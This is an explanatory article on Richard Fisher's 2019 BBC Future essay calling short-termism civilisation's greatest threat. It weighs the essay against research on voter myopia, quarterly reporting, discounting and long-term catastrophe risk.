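# Richard Fisher's essay "The perils of short-termism: Civilisation's greatest threat"

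## What is the essay, and what does it argue?

"The perils of short-termism: Civilisation's greatest threat" is an essay by the journalist Richard Fisher. BBC Future, BBC.com's science, technology and health website, published it in January 2019 to open "Deep Civilisation", a series about humanity's long-term past and future. Short-termism means giving near-term results more weight than their long-run consequences justify. For example, a company is short-termist if it skips maintenance to make this quarter's accounts look better and then suffers breakdowns later. Favouring the present can also be sensible, as when a hospital treats tonight's emergencies before it plans next year's wards.

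Fisher came to the subject through geology, which he studied at Durham University. He found he had more fun reviewing DJ nights for a student website, and took a postgraduate degree in magazine journalism at City University of London. This account comes from Knight Science Journalism's *Meet Richard Fisher* (2020), a profile by a science-writing student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Fisher held a fellowship in the year after the essay. According to his own website, he had earlier been features and news editor at the magazine New Scientist and then managing editor at the BBC. By early 2020 he had edited BBC Future for five years. The student thought he had kept a geologist's ability to see the world over long stretches of time.

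Fisher also commissioned the series, and his essay explained the purpose of the other pieces. In an announcement reproduced by the Long Now Foundation, an American non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, BBC Future promised to "stand back from the daily news cycle" and look at multi-generational thinking "in all its forms". Anders Sandberg, who wrote the last essay, lists fourteen in all. They include Luke Kemp on whether civilisation is heading for collapse, Simon Beard on the long effort to tell right from wrong, and Brandon Ambrosino on how and why religion evolved. Fisher had just written about the work of some of the contributors, including the philosopher Roman Krznaric, who wrote on redesigning democracy for the long term, and the risk researcher Seth Baum, who wrote on how catastrophes can change humanity's course.

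### From one child to the far future

This outline of the essay is based on published accounts of it, not on the essay itself. The two most informative accounts come from the Long Now Foundation, which is building one of the projects that the essay presents as a remedy, and from Baum, lead author of a paper that the essay discusses at length. Both were pleased with the essay and had little reason to dwell on its weak points, but their accounts are still good evidence of what it contains.

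According to the Foundation, Fisher begins with his young daughter, who might live to see the year 2100. He had often read about that year, which journalists constantly cite as a milestone, but connecting it to his daughter made him notice how seldom people consider the long term in daily life.

Fisher retold the story some years later for the Intergenerational Foundation, a British charity, while introducing his book on the subject. His daughter, Grace, would be eighty-six in 2100, and he imagines her at a New Year's Eve party with her own family. He then lists the kinds of headlines in which he usually sees that year mentioned: rising seas threaten to drown cities, nearly half of all species could vanish, automation will leave people without jobs, and humanity has a one in six chance of extinction by the end of the century.

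The opening avoids the hard philosophical question of what people owe to those who do not exist yet, because Grace is already alive. A reader who accepts that her interests in 2100 matter is already considering the next eighty years. Fisher wants to look further ahead. In the passage that the Foundation quotes, he asks whether altruism could stretch to people "we might never live to see", and affection for one's own child does not settle that. In an interview, European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2020), he called the question of what we owe to strangers in the future "deeply difficult" and said he was still wrestling with how far people are responsible for what they leave behind. He called the worst of it "malignant heirlooms", such as ocean plastic and buried nuclear waste.

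Fisher moves from discussing his daughter to claiming that society as a whole neglects the long run. His explanation is partly psychological. He links short-termism to present bias, a person's extra preference for rewards available now over larger ones later. As an invented example, suppose someone chooses £100 today over £110 in a month, but chooses £110 in a year and a month over £100 in a year. Both choices offer £10 more for waiting an extra month, so someone equally impatient in both cases would choose the same way each time. This person chooses differently because one of the rewards in the first case is available immediately.

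Why people favour the present over the future is a matter of conjecture. *Cognitive bias and how to improve sustainable decision making*, a review of psychological obstacles to greener choices, suggests that this preference evolved because, in a harsh and unpredictable environment, ancestors who put too much effort into future needs were less likely to survive and have children. The review connects the preference to environmental problems, where the costs of acting fall now and the rewards come much later. Fisher uses the idea in roughly the same way, though applying it to governments and firms as well as individuals requires a further step.

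The essay then needs some picture of what the long run might hold, and it takes one from Baum's paper. Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, define a trajectory as the path civilisation takes over the whole period in which it could continue to exist. They sort the possibilities into four types:

- **Status quo:** civilisation carries on into the distant future in something like its current state.
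- **Catastrophe:** one or more events do it significant harm.
- **Technological transformation:** radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course.
- **Astronomical:** it expands beyond the Earth.

Baum reported in a notice for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), the think tank he directs, that Fisher's essay covers all four. The February 11, 2019 issue of the *EA Newsletter*, for followers of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), also mentioned that the essay featured the paper.

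Some catastrophes in this scheme are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people and set industry back two centuries would be a catastrophe trajectory, but not an existential one if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Usage is not always this strict. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, in its *Six Month Report* (2019), describes its subject as risks that could lead to "civilizational collapse or human extinction", without requiring that the collapse be permanent. The trajectories paper matters to Fisher's case because, if civilisation could last for an enormously long time, the losses from a failure of foresight this century might far exceed the damage done by 2100.

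### The remedies

The rest of the essay surveys people and projects that try to get society to think further ahead. According to the Foundation, this part is extensive, and much of it concerns art and engineering.

Krznaric, the survey's theorist, explains his thinking in a later essay for the Long Now Foundation, *Six Ways to Think Long Term*, which draws on research for his book *The Good Ancestor*. He complains that businesses can barely see past the next quarterly report and that the public is addicted to round-the-clock news. But he is also impatient with calls for more long-term thinking, because "almost nobody really knows what it is". He therefore breaks long-term thinking into several distinct ways of thinking that people can practise.

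The 10,000 Year Clock is a mechanical clock inside a mountain in West Texas. Fortune (2018) reported that it would be 500 feet tall, cost $42 million and tick once a year. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and one of the clock's backers, called it "a symbol for long-term thinking". In *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock*, Hillis recalls that the Texas clock was supposed to be a practice run for one in Nevada, and that the builders had to invent a robot to cut a spiral staircase through solid rock. When he wrote, the clock was unfinished and he did not yet know its final cost.

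Longplayer, by the musician and artist Jem Finer, is a piece of music that lasts a thousand years and then repeats. In *How will we Be long?*, its custodians describe listening posts and live performances, and say they think of it less as a single composition than as a mixture of sound, code, places and conversations. The main exercise may be handing it on to successors many times so that it keeps going.

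The artist Katie Paterson created the Future Library in Oslo, to which authors such as Margaret Atwood submit books that no one will read until 2114. Katie Paterson's *The Art Of Thinking In Deep Time* presents a film Fisher later made about her work for the BBC. Contributing to the library takes a greater sacrifice than visiting the clock, because a novelist who takes part gives up most of her present audience for one she will never meet.

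Deep time, the phrase in that film's title, means time on the scale of geology and the universe. Climate-KIC's *The Long Time*, an essay on culture and long-term thinking, counts it as one of five routes into the long term and suggests that contact with such spans can produce awe at the richness of life on Earth. The theory behind these projects is that changing people's sense of time changes what they care about, which in turn changes their decisions. The first link is easy to believe for anyone who has stood at the edge of a canyon, but the second is much harder to show.

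### The argument in steps

The premises and conclusion below are a rough outline of the essay's argument. "Reported" marks a step that one of the accounts attributes to the essay, and "inferred" marks a step that the argument seems to need but no account states.

1. Contemporary society gives the long run little attention. (Reported, by both Baum and the Foundation.)
2. This neglect will probably have devastating effects on the future. (Reported, by the Foundation.)
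3. The people who would suffer those effects matter, including people whom nobody now alive will meet. (Inferred, from the question about altruism.)
4. The longevity of civilisation depends on people "extending our frame of reference in time". (Reported; Fisher presents it as the idea his thinkers have in common.)
5. People and institutions can learn to take a longer view. (Inferred; otherwise there would be little point in surveying remedies.)
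6. Short-termism lies behind the other great dangers, because it keeps societies from dealing with them, and this makes it worse than any one of them. (Inferred.)

**Conclusion:** short-termism is civilisation's greatest threat, and societies should work to overcome it. (The first half is reported, from the title; the second is inferred from the survey of remedies.)

The reported steps support the claim that short-termism is dangerous, but they do not rank it above nuclear war or a pandemic. The superlative in the title needs something like the sixth step to support it. BBC Future's own publicity came close to supplying such a step. The listing for Hay Festival's *Long-termism*, a panel discussion in the Deep Civilisation season, puts short-termism "at the root of many of the challenges we face". This causal claim is more modest than the title's, since something can be at the root of many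 problems without being the greatest of them. Baum's notice refers only to a widespread tendency to focus on very short-term issues.

The word "depends" is also ambiguous. It could mean that civilisation will certainly fail unless people think further ahead, or only that its chances improve if they do. The weaker claim is plausible and is enough to justify the remedies, but not to justify the title's description of short-termism as civilisation's greatest threat.

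### What pushes people towards the short term

In 2020, during his MIT fellowship, Fisher explained the causes of short-termism to two interviewers, though he may have developed some of these ideas after writing the essay. He told the European Science-Media Hub that humans can "mentally time travel". A person can recall an early memory, then imagine their life decades ahead, then picture the end of the universe. In his view, people are short-sighted because other psychological and cultural factors nudge them away from using this ability, not because they lack it.

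Fisher calls the cultural pressures "temporal stresses", and his examples in the interview are capitalism's focus on short-term growth and the rise of populist politics. The Knight Science Journalism profile lists the cycles that set the pace: four-year political terms, three-month financial quarters and ever-shorter news cycles. "Politicians themselves are not incentivized to think about the long-term," he says, giving the example of a politician who knows the world is moving towards renewable energy but is up for re-election in a district of coal-mining voters.

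The coal example helps distinguish temporal stresses from present bias, because the politician may not have that bias. She may be patient and foresee coal's decline twenty years ahead, yet still defend the mines because the voters who decide her future work in them. Present bias is a quirk in how a person weighs rewards, but a temporal stress can change the behaviour of someone without that quirk. This difference affects which remedies could work. For example, a thousand-year piece of music might extend the politician's sense of time without changing how her district votes.

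Fisher applies the same reasoning to journalism, his own trade. He told the Hub that many news organisations are "structurally unprepared" to cover climate change, because their programmes and homepages are built to report the past 24 hours and climate change happens over decades. Adding an extra story doesn't fix this. Fisher wants organisations to invest in other kinds of journalism and reward reporters for looking into the deep past and further future. He sees a similar problem in science, where research often passes from one generation to the next but scientists are under constant pressure to publish. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

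He also thinks the pressures have a history. In the Middle Ages, he says, people often saw time as cyclical, marked by the seasons and the rise and fall of rulers. In the 1700s, European intellectuals imagined life centuries ahead and early geologists began to grasp the age of the Earth, a change the historian Lucian Hölscher calls the "discovery of the future". Fisher says it was short-lived. A historian would want to qualify this quick sketch of several hundred years, but it supports Fisher's hope that a society's sense of the future can change. He argues that the problem is acute now because climate change, pandemics, biodiversity collapse and antibiotic resistance can only be solved with a longer-term mindset.

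Fisher called short-termism civilisation's greatest threat in the essay, but he had not settled how deep-rooted it is. He later began a fellowship project to find out how it became so widespread, and whether people have always been short-termist or became so only recently.

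## Do elections, quarterly reporting and the news cycle make societies short-sighted?

Fisher's claims about temporal stresses are about cause and effect, so researchers can test them. In the electoral version, a government pays for something that brings benefits only after the next election, and voters who have seen only the cost choose someone else. Politicians notice this and stop funding such projects. This explanation requires voters to undervalue distant benefits and politicians to act as though voters do.

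### What voters reward

Disasters make a good test because a government can spend money before or after them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal spending records to votes in US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. Their model compared each county with itself over time and controlled for national conditions in each election year.

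Relief spending won votes for the president's party. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, and an extra vote cost roughly $27,000 on average. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although it was a much better use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle. Including later years raises the estimate to about $15, assuming that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and that defences lose 6% of their value annually. The $15 is an average across projects that governments chose to fund, so additional projects might prevent less damage. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

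Healy and Malhotra's own tests suggest that something other than short-sightedness explains this result, though it looks like the failure Fisher describes. They split relief into payments to individuals and collective help such as clearing debris, and found that only the payments won votes. Impatience does not explain the difference, because clearing debris helps people about as soon as a cheque does. Voters seem to reward money paid to them personally. The estimate for personal preparedness payments, such as grants to raise houses above flood level, is too imprecise to show whether voters would reward those too.

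Healy and Malhotra also looked at spending in the final year before an election, found much the same effects as over three years, and concluded that shortsightedness was probably not the reason. But their test suggests only that voters remember what a government did two years ago, and Fisher's worry is about foresight.

Election results are a poor guide to whether voters want disaster prevention, because voters cannot reward a flood wall they have never heard of. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short therefore asked people directly in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A second survey in 2023 found a similar preference, which suggests that the 2021 result was not just caution brought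 on by Covid.

People can favour prevention in a survey without considering its cost, so Gilens and colleagues included the cost in theirs. Respondents rated hypothetical governors seeking re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief. Others had declined to spend more because of those costs. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

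Real votes offer some support too. Gilens and colleagues found eleven disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums. One more defeat would have reversed the comparison, so the result shows at most that voters are not especially likely to reject prevention measures.

The two studies can both be right. In the survey, respondents learned about a governor's prevention spending as easily as about relief, but outside it, relief gets television coverage and a strengthened dam does not. Voters may want prevention but rarely find out who provided it. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a national survey experiment, also found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators wrongly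 believe their constituents care more about relief. If that is common, part of the problem is that politicians misjudge voters, and a politician who advertised her flood wall might win votes.

### Impatience or distrust?

People prefer earlier benefits even when the later ones are explained to them, so better publicity would not entirely solve the problem. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) investigates why. Their earlier conference paper, *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), describes an online experiment with 1,067 American adults. Everyone read a short brief on Social Security, the US public pension system. It said the program would run short of money, and that a modest tax rise and benefit cut now would avoid much larger ones later. Participants were randomly told that the shortfall was five, ten or forty years away.

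On a scale from 0 to 1, support for reform was about 0.10 higher when the problem was five years away than when it was forty years away. Having a degree, or being ten years older, was associated with roughly the same difference in support. Timing therefore affected support, but people still took the distant future into account.

In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, a later summary for general readers, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) report that timing made a difference only to people with little trust in government. Telling some participants that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping" also shrank the effect of timing. They conclude that people mostly doubt whether the promised benefits will arrive, since a government might later spend money collected for pensions on something else, such as fighter jets.

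Distrust of this kind differs from present bias. Someone who takes £100 today over £110 next month may be impatient, or may know that the person making the offer never pays his debts. In the second case, taking the £100 is sensible, and thinking more about the far future would not change that.

The evidence for the timing effect is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it. Jacobs and Matthews could not assign trust at random, as they did the dates, and people who trust the government may differ from others in ways that also affect their patience. In the 2008 paper, reassuring participants that the reform would work barely changed how likely they thought it was to work. There is also contrary evidence from an experiment in Finland by Christensen and Rapeli, described in *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism* (Ogami, 2024), a review of 57 studies. Support fell markedly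 for policies whose benefits were 20 to 30 years away, and trust in parliament, parties and politicians made no difference.

Selfishness is another possible explanation, since a voter of seventy will not see most benefits that arrive in forty years, but it explains little of the pattern found in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2024). Barnfield asked 2,405 people in the United Kingdom to choose between pairs of invented policies for saving lives, which differed in cost, the number of lives saved and how soon they would work. People chose a policy about 8 percentage points less often if its benefits would come shortly after their own death than if they would come during their lifetime, and 14 points less often if the benefits would come long after their death. Someone who cared only about policies she would live to see would have no reason to distinguish between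 shortly after her death and long after it.

Participants also gave more weight to the number of lives saved than to the date, and they generally preferred a larger benefit later to a smaller one sooner. But nobody in the experiment had to pay for anything, and voters may be less willing to help future generations when it raises their own taxes.

If distrust is even half of the problem, it calls for different remedies from the ones in Fisher's essay. A dedicated fund, for example, addresses one reason voters refuse to invest. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found Americans more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment when the law would keep the money in such a fund. Respondents were also much more willing to pay fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project.

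### What politicians do

If elections shorten politicians' time horizons, governments should adopt fewer long-term policies as polling day approaches, and sometimes they do. In one study that Ogami reviews, democracies passed fewer climate laws in election years. In another, ruling parties in 125 countries tended to produce fewer environmental laws and regulations in the year before a legislative election.

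Members of the US House of Representatives, including those who had received large donations from the oil and gas industry, were more likely to vote for environmental measures before an election. An approaching election makes politicians pay more attention to voters. Whether that makes them more short-sighted depends on what voters want, or on what politicians think they want. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas surveyed more than 1,500 elected politicians for *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*. According to Ogami, they found no evidence that a nearby election discouraged Canadian local politicians from investing in infrastructure. Barnfield cites the same research as finding that politicians favour the short term if they believe citizens want them to.

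Being safe from defeat may matter more than the date of the election. Jacobs studied pension reform in Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and concluded that governments need some electoral safety before they will impose costs now for benefits later. Ogami also reports that rich democracies with less electoral competition tend to have higher petrol taxes. This evidence is the best support for Fisher's view of politicians' incentives.

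Elections appear to make some Swedish local politicians less willing to support projects that would start after the next vote. Cronert and Nyman (2023), in *Do voters' biases impede future‐oriented policy‐making?*, surveyed 3,925 local councillors and focused on those in governing coalitions. Because politicians may not admit to timing projects for elections, the survey asked how many circumstances on a list would make them less likely to support a proposed cycle path, without asking which ones. It randomly gave each councillor either a list of four circumstances or the same list with a fifth, that work would not start until after the next election. The fifth item should therefore account for any difference between the two groups' average answers. The longer list raised the average by 0.175, which means that the delay put off about 17% of councillors in governing coalitions. The effect was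 more than three times as large among those who thought their re-election a toss-up as among those who were sure of it.

Elections do sway some politicians, but their concern was when construction would start. A cycle path that lasts for fifty years can still appeal to them, provided that voters see work under way before the election. Municipal spending from 1998 to 2018 is consistent with this, as investment rose by about 0.2 to 0.25% of local GDP when a governing coalition's prospects went from certain re-election to an even chance. Electoral competition may favour long-lived projects that people can see, such as bridges, and do little for less visible ones, such as disease surveillance.

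Swedish municipalities can also borrow to invest but must cover their day-to-day spending from revenue, which makes building an unusually convenient way to court voters. Cronert and Nyman conclude that most politicians think competition stimulates investment, but the councillors' answers supported this only weakly. On balance, councillors did not expect to win votes by spending a larger share on investment, though they thought it would go down better with voters than cutting investment.

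Some real legislators behave like Fisher's politician in a coal district. Ogami cites a study by Kono in which US legislators were less likely to vote for carbon taxes and similar measures if many of their constituents worked in carbon-intensive industries. Generous unemployment benefits made those legislators more willing to vote for them. The benefits reduce the losses of the people the policy would hurt most, and that appears to be enough to move some votes without giving anyone a longer view of history.

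### Quarterly reporting

Quarterly capitalism means running companies to meet three-monthly earnings targets, with investors taking the place of voters. Suppose a drug company is about to fall £5 million short of the quarterly profit that analysts expect. A miss would probably lower the share price, and the chief executive owns a lot of shares. She can close the gap this quarter by postponing a £5 million trial. Any income from the drug that the trial might have produced would have come ten years later, after her retirement.

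However, investors need not be misled by this. A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, so investors who noticed the missing trial should value the shares less. This explanation holds only if investors cannot see what the company has cut, or plan to sell before the cut reduces profits. It is also unclear whether the reporting schedule is to blame. A company can publish quarterly figures without promising to hit a target, and one that reports twice a year can still cut spending to hit a half-yearly target.

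The United States may soon relax its quarterly reporting schedule. In *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, proposed letting companies choose to file a half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of the quarterly Form 10-Q. According to *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026), the SEC released the plan on 5 May 2026, and the new form would require the same types of information as the old one.

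Many investors oppose the SEC's proposal for less frequent earnings reports. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reported that three bodies for finance professionals, the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute, had warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients. A campaign page, Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), reports more than 200,000 public comments and 99% opposition, citing a tracker at Ohio State University. The page says the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, thinks the letters reflect a misunderstanding of the proposal. When Zach (2026) wrote *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* on 2 October, the rule was still a proposal and had drawn more opposition than any other in federal history.

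The 99 per cent figure doesn't come from a random sample, because people choose whether to write to a regulator, and campaigns like this one urge them to. The letters also have little bearing on Fisher's diagnosis, since half-yearly reports could both leave investors knowing less and lead managers to plan further ahead.

Adopting the rule might not show whether quarterly reporting makes companies short-sighted either, because companies would choose whether to switch. Those that switched might already be more patient, or might have bad news to delay, and in either case a simple comparison with companies that kept reporting quarterly would be misleading. Regulators would learn more by requiring some companies to switch before others and tracking their spending on research and equipment.

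### The news cycle

Fisher says newsrooms built around the past 24 hours handle slow stories badly, and he mainly blames how they are organised. He told the European Science-Media Hub that change would take leadership within news organisations, and that journalists would need to work with digital designers on new ways to deliver such stories. He calls the excuse that climate change does not fit the daily agenda "20th Century thinking" and an "abdication of our responsibilities as journalists".

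An editor's account is some evidence of how newsrooms work, but weaker evidence of how they affect everyone else. Even if the public now drops each topic sooner than it used to, governments would not necessarily make worse decisions as a result. A parliament can work steadily through a ten-year plan that nobody is talking about, and the lack of attention may make that easier.

The disaster research suggests one way the news could matter. Healy and Malhotra thought that journalists might publicise dramatic relief efforts and overlook routine preparedness, leaving voters to judge a president on relief alone. They could not test this because they had no measure of news coverage. They cite Besley and Burgess, who found that politicians in India respond more aggressively to crises where the media have a greater presence. That helps people in a crisis, but it may also draw attention and money towards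 relief.

Mullin and Hansen found a more encouraging effect in an experiment that Ogami reviews. They told some local politicians in the United States about local news coverage of infrastructure failures. Those who had faced an opponent at their last election became more willing to raise fees for infrastructure investment. This fits poorly with the idea that news and elections both push people towards the short term, because together they made these politicians readier to invest for the long term. But it suits Fisher's practical advice, since a reporter who covers a burst water main can also ask why nobody replaced it.

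The experiments on voters and politicians directly test whether elections make societies short-sighted. They support a narrower claim than Fisher's: elections discourage spending that voters cannot see, do not trust or must pay for themselves. The evidence on quarterly reporting and the news cycle comes from letters to a regulator and an editor's experience, not direct tests, so it cannot show whether either does more or less harm than elections.

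## Is short-termism really the greatest threat?

The title of Fisher's essay could mean that short-termism is a greater danger than nuclear war or pandemics, or that it is a common reason why societies fail to deal with all such dangers. More than four years later, the summary of Futures Podcast's *The Long View w/ Richard Fisher* (2023) still described him as explaining why short-termism is the greatest threat to civilisation, so the title may be more than a headline writer's exaggeration.

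Ranking dangers requires estimating how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Short-termism is hard to rank because it kills people through other dangers, such as floods that nobody prepared for and diseases that nobody watched for. Comparing it with a pandemic is like asking whether smoking is deadlier than lung cancer. Smoking also causes heart disease, so we can answer that question only after working out how many deaths from each disease are due to smoking.

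The common-cause reading needs the same kind of calculation. As an invented example, suppose that war, disease and some new technology each have a 2% chance of destroying civilisation this century. If ending short-termism would halve each risk, the total would fall by about three percentage points, compared with about two from abolishing war. If it would cut each risk by only a quarter, the total would fall by about 1.5 points, and abolishing war would do more good. With three equal dangers, the essay's title is right only if short-termism accounts for more than a third of the risk. The published accounts of the essay include no estimate of that share.

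Short-termism would also have to outweigh other common causes, such as rivalry and distrust. Two rival governments that both plan for the next century might still build nuclear weapons because each fears that the other will. Distrust may explain some of voters' reluctance to pay for distant benefits. The most useful evidence would come from comparing similar countries that face the same danger but have different planning horizons. If those that planned further ahead prepared much better, Fisher's case would be stronger.

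### How much could be lost

The essay's best support on the size of the stakes is *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, the source of its four trajectories. The day after Fisher's essay appeared, co-author Häggström (2019) welcomed it in *Recognized by the BBC for our work on the long-term future*. Baum and Sandberg, who also co-wrote the paper, wrote essays for the series, so those essays are not an independent check on the paper.

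Baum and his co-authors think the status quo is unlikely to last. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in between a few hundred million and a few billion years, and mass extinctions have happened often enough that today's civilisation would probably not survive until then. They also expect a major transformation relatively soon, because technology and society are changing fast and agriculture and industry have already remade human life. They admit they may be underestimating how durable the present order is, but think people living inside it could just as easily overestimate its durability.

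These reasons apply to very different stretches of time. Only the argument from rapid change bears on whether the next few decades are unusually important; the Sun's fate, for example, does not. The argument from rapid change is also the most speculative of the reasons.

The paper is more useful on what happens after a catastrophe. Baum and colleagues expect that survivors who lost agriculture would probably recover it, but they are much less confident about industry, which has arisen only once, in Britain, and may have needed an unlikely combination of conditions. Earlier generations would also have used up the most easily extracted fossil fuels and metal ores, though survivors could mine ruined cities for metal and get power from rivers. Baum and colleagues tentatively give a civilisation that lost industry roughly even odds of ever regaining it. A disaster that left millions alive could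 therefore do permanent damage, and they conclude that extinction risks may not be categorically more important than the largest risks short of extinction.

Civilisation could have a vast future if it avoids such disasters. The galaxy may contain tens of billions of planets that people could settle, and stars will keep shining for about a hundred trillion years. GCRI reports that Baum's essay for the series described "an incredibly bright future" if humanity avoids or recovers from catastrophes, and possibly permanent harm if it fails.

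The authors leave open what anyone should do about this. They work through one ethical view as an example, without endorsing it: that all welfare counts equally, whenever it occurs. Someone who holds this view might give priority to any of the following:

- preventing human extinction
- preventing disasters that would permanently end advanced civilisation
- speeding up new technology and making sure it does good
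- doing the same for space settlement
- improving welfare now, on the grounds that present choices will not change the long run or that nobody can tell how they would

They doubt the last of these because they see many ways to affect the long run, but they do not choose among the others. They also do not assume that a bigger future would be better. New technology could allow mass enslavement, for example, and settling space could then spread the misery. The argument that we must protect civilisation because it could last a very long time therefore also depends on its future probably being worth having. The paper does not measure how much short-termism contributes to any catastrophe, so it supports Fisher on what there is to lose but neither supports nor undermines his claim about the cause.

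### Discounting the future

How much a distant loss should count today depends partly on discounting, which economists use to compare costs and benefits that arrive at different times. The usual formula is:

PV = B/(1+r)^t

PV is the value today of a benefit B that arrives in t years. The discount rate, r, is the yearly percentage by which a future benefit is marked down. A benefit of £1,000,000 in 100 years is worth about £52,000 today at 3% and about £370,000 at 1%. A flood barrier that costs £100,000 now and prevents £1,000,000 of damage a century later is therefore worth building at 1% but not at 3%.

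There are several reasons to discount:

- **Growth:** £52,000 invested at 3% a year becomes about £1,000,000 in a century, so a government that spends the money on something else gives up that return.
- **Wealth:** if people in the future are richer, an extra pound will do less for them.
- **Uncertainty:** the benefit may never arrive, or nobody may be left to enjoy it.
- **Impatience:** people simply prefer to have good things sooner.

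Individuals can be extremely impatient. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite an analysis of many experiments that puts adults' average discount rate at about 33% a year, though estimates vary enormously. At that rate, a benefit loses nearly as much value in ten years as it would in a hundred at 3%. But economists typically use rates of around 5% to model whole economies. This gap is a problem for arguments like Fisher's, which move from individual psychology to the behaviour of societies, because a society may be much more patient than its members appear in experiments.

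The ethical objection to discounting is clearest when the benefit is a life saved. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today counts as much as about 19 deaths in 100 years, or about 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. It is hard to see why someone's death should matter less because of when she was born. Krznaric objects to discounting in *The Good Ancestor*, and complains that governments and businesses use it to justify avoiding projects with high upfront costs and long-term benefits.

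However, the objection does not apply equally to all four reasons. Someone can accept that money grows and still refuse to treat later lives as less important. The argument from wealth reverses if climate damage leaves future people poorer. So whether a government that uses a 3% rate is being short-termist depends on why it chose that rate and what it is discounting.

Discounting also matters much less for dangers that could arrive soon. At a 3% annual discount rate, a loss ten years away keeps about three-quarters of its weight. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that the case for preventing nuclear wars and pandemics does not depend on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They think democratic governments cannot base their policy on the longtermist argument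 because it would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive now. Baum (2015), in *The far future argument for confronting catastrophic threats to humanity*, had likewise looked for other ways to motivate people who care only about the near future or their own communities.

If Shulman and Thornley are right, governments are neglecting dangers that even voters who look only twenty years ahead should want them to tackle. Fisher could reply that this shows how severe short-termism has become. But governments might also neglect a danger because they don't believe in it, or because each hopes that another country will pay.

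### Can danger make people short-sighted?

Fisher treats short-termism as a cause of danger, but the economists Growiec and Prettner argue that it is also a result of danger. In their model, each year a person has a chance m of dying and humanity has a chance M of dying out. Someone who cares only about herself does not care whether she dies alone or with everyone else, so she gives next year's consumption a weight of (1 − m)(1 − M), the chance that she will be alive to enjoy it.

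If she cares about her descendants as much as herself, the weight becomes (1 − m)(1 − M)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1, and she discounts only for M, the risk of extinction. Extinction still matters because it would leave no descendants to enjoy what she does not live to enjoy.

In this model, if people come to believe that the annual risk of extinction is 1% rather than 0.1%, a benefit that arrives in a century falls from about 90% of its full weight to about 37%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that greater danger weakens the incentive to invest in avoiding it, which is the paradox in their title.

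A simple extension of the model shows that the paradox depends on how much a project reduces the risk in each world. If every year of human survival is equally valuable, humanity can expect about 100 more years at an annual risk of 1%, and about 1,000 at 0.1%. A project that cuts this year's risk by 0.05 percentage points adds about 18 days of expected survival in the more dangerous world and half a year in the safer one, which is consistent with the paradox. But a project that halves this year's risk adds about half a year in both. Greater danger therefore weakens the incentive only if a large risk is harder to cut by a given proportion than a small one.

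Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. People who believed that a measure would work could support it while lowering their estimate of the danger. This exception is large, because almost everyone who proposes a defence against asteroids expects it to work.

The argument is also theoretical, with no data on whether people become less patient when they learn about extinction risks. Growiec and Prettner think that governments now behave as though the risk were close to zero. If so, the mechanism can't explain much of today's neglect, because it starts only when people take the danger seriously. Some of the impatience it predicts would also be reasonable, since it makes sense to give less weight to 2126 if there may be nobody alive then, although the result may look the same as short-termism.

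In a companion study, *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask what a benevolent planner would pay to avoid extinction caused by AI that does all economically valuable work better than people. They find that even a low risk justifies substantial spending. This is compatible with the paradox, since the public can become less willing to pay for prevention even when it is well worth the cost. In *The Paradox of Doom*, they suggest building farsightedness into institutions, for example through binding treaties on weapons and carbon prices.

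If Growiec and Prettner are right, alarming people could backfire, which is awkward for Fisher. A reader who believes the headline about a one in six chance of extinction and sees no remedy would have a reason to care less about 2100.

### Harm that has already arrived

A more fundamental objection is that the problem isn't really about time. In *Is Long-Term Thinking a Trap?*, Bastian (2024) argues that blaming short-term thinking hides inequality and harms that are already happening. She does not discuss Fisher's essay, but one of her two main examples is the 10,000 Year Clock, which is among the essay's remedies. The other is Kim Stanley Robinson's climate novel *The Ministry for the Future*, in which a character explains the "tragedy of the time horizon", where people cannot imagine the suffering their actions will cause decades later.

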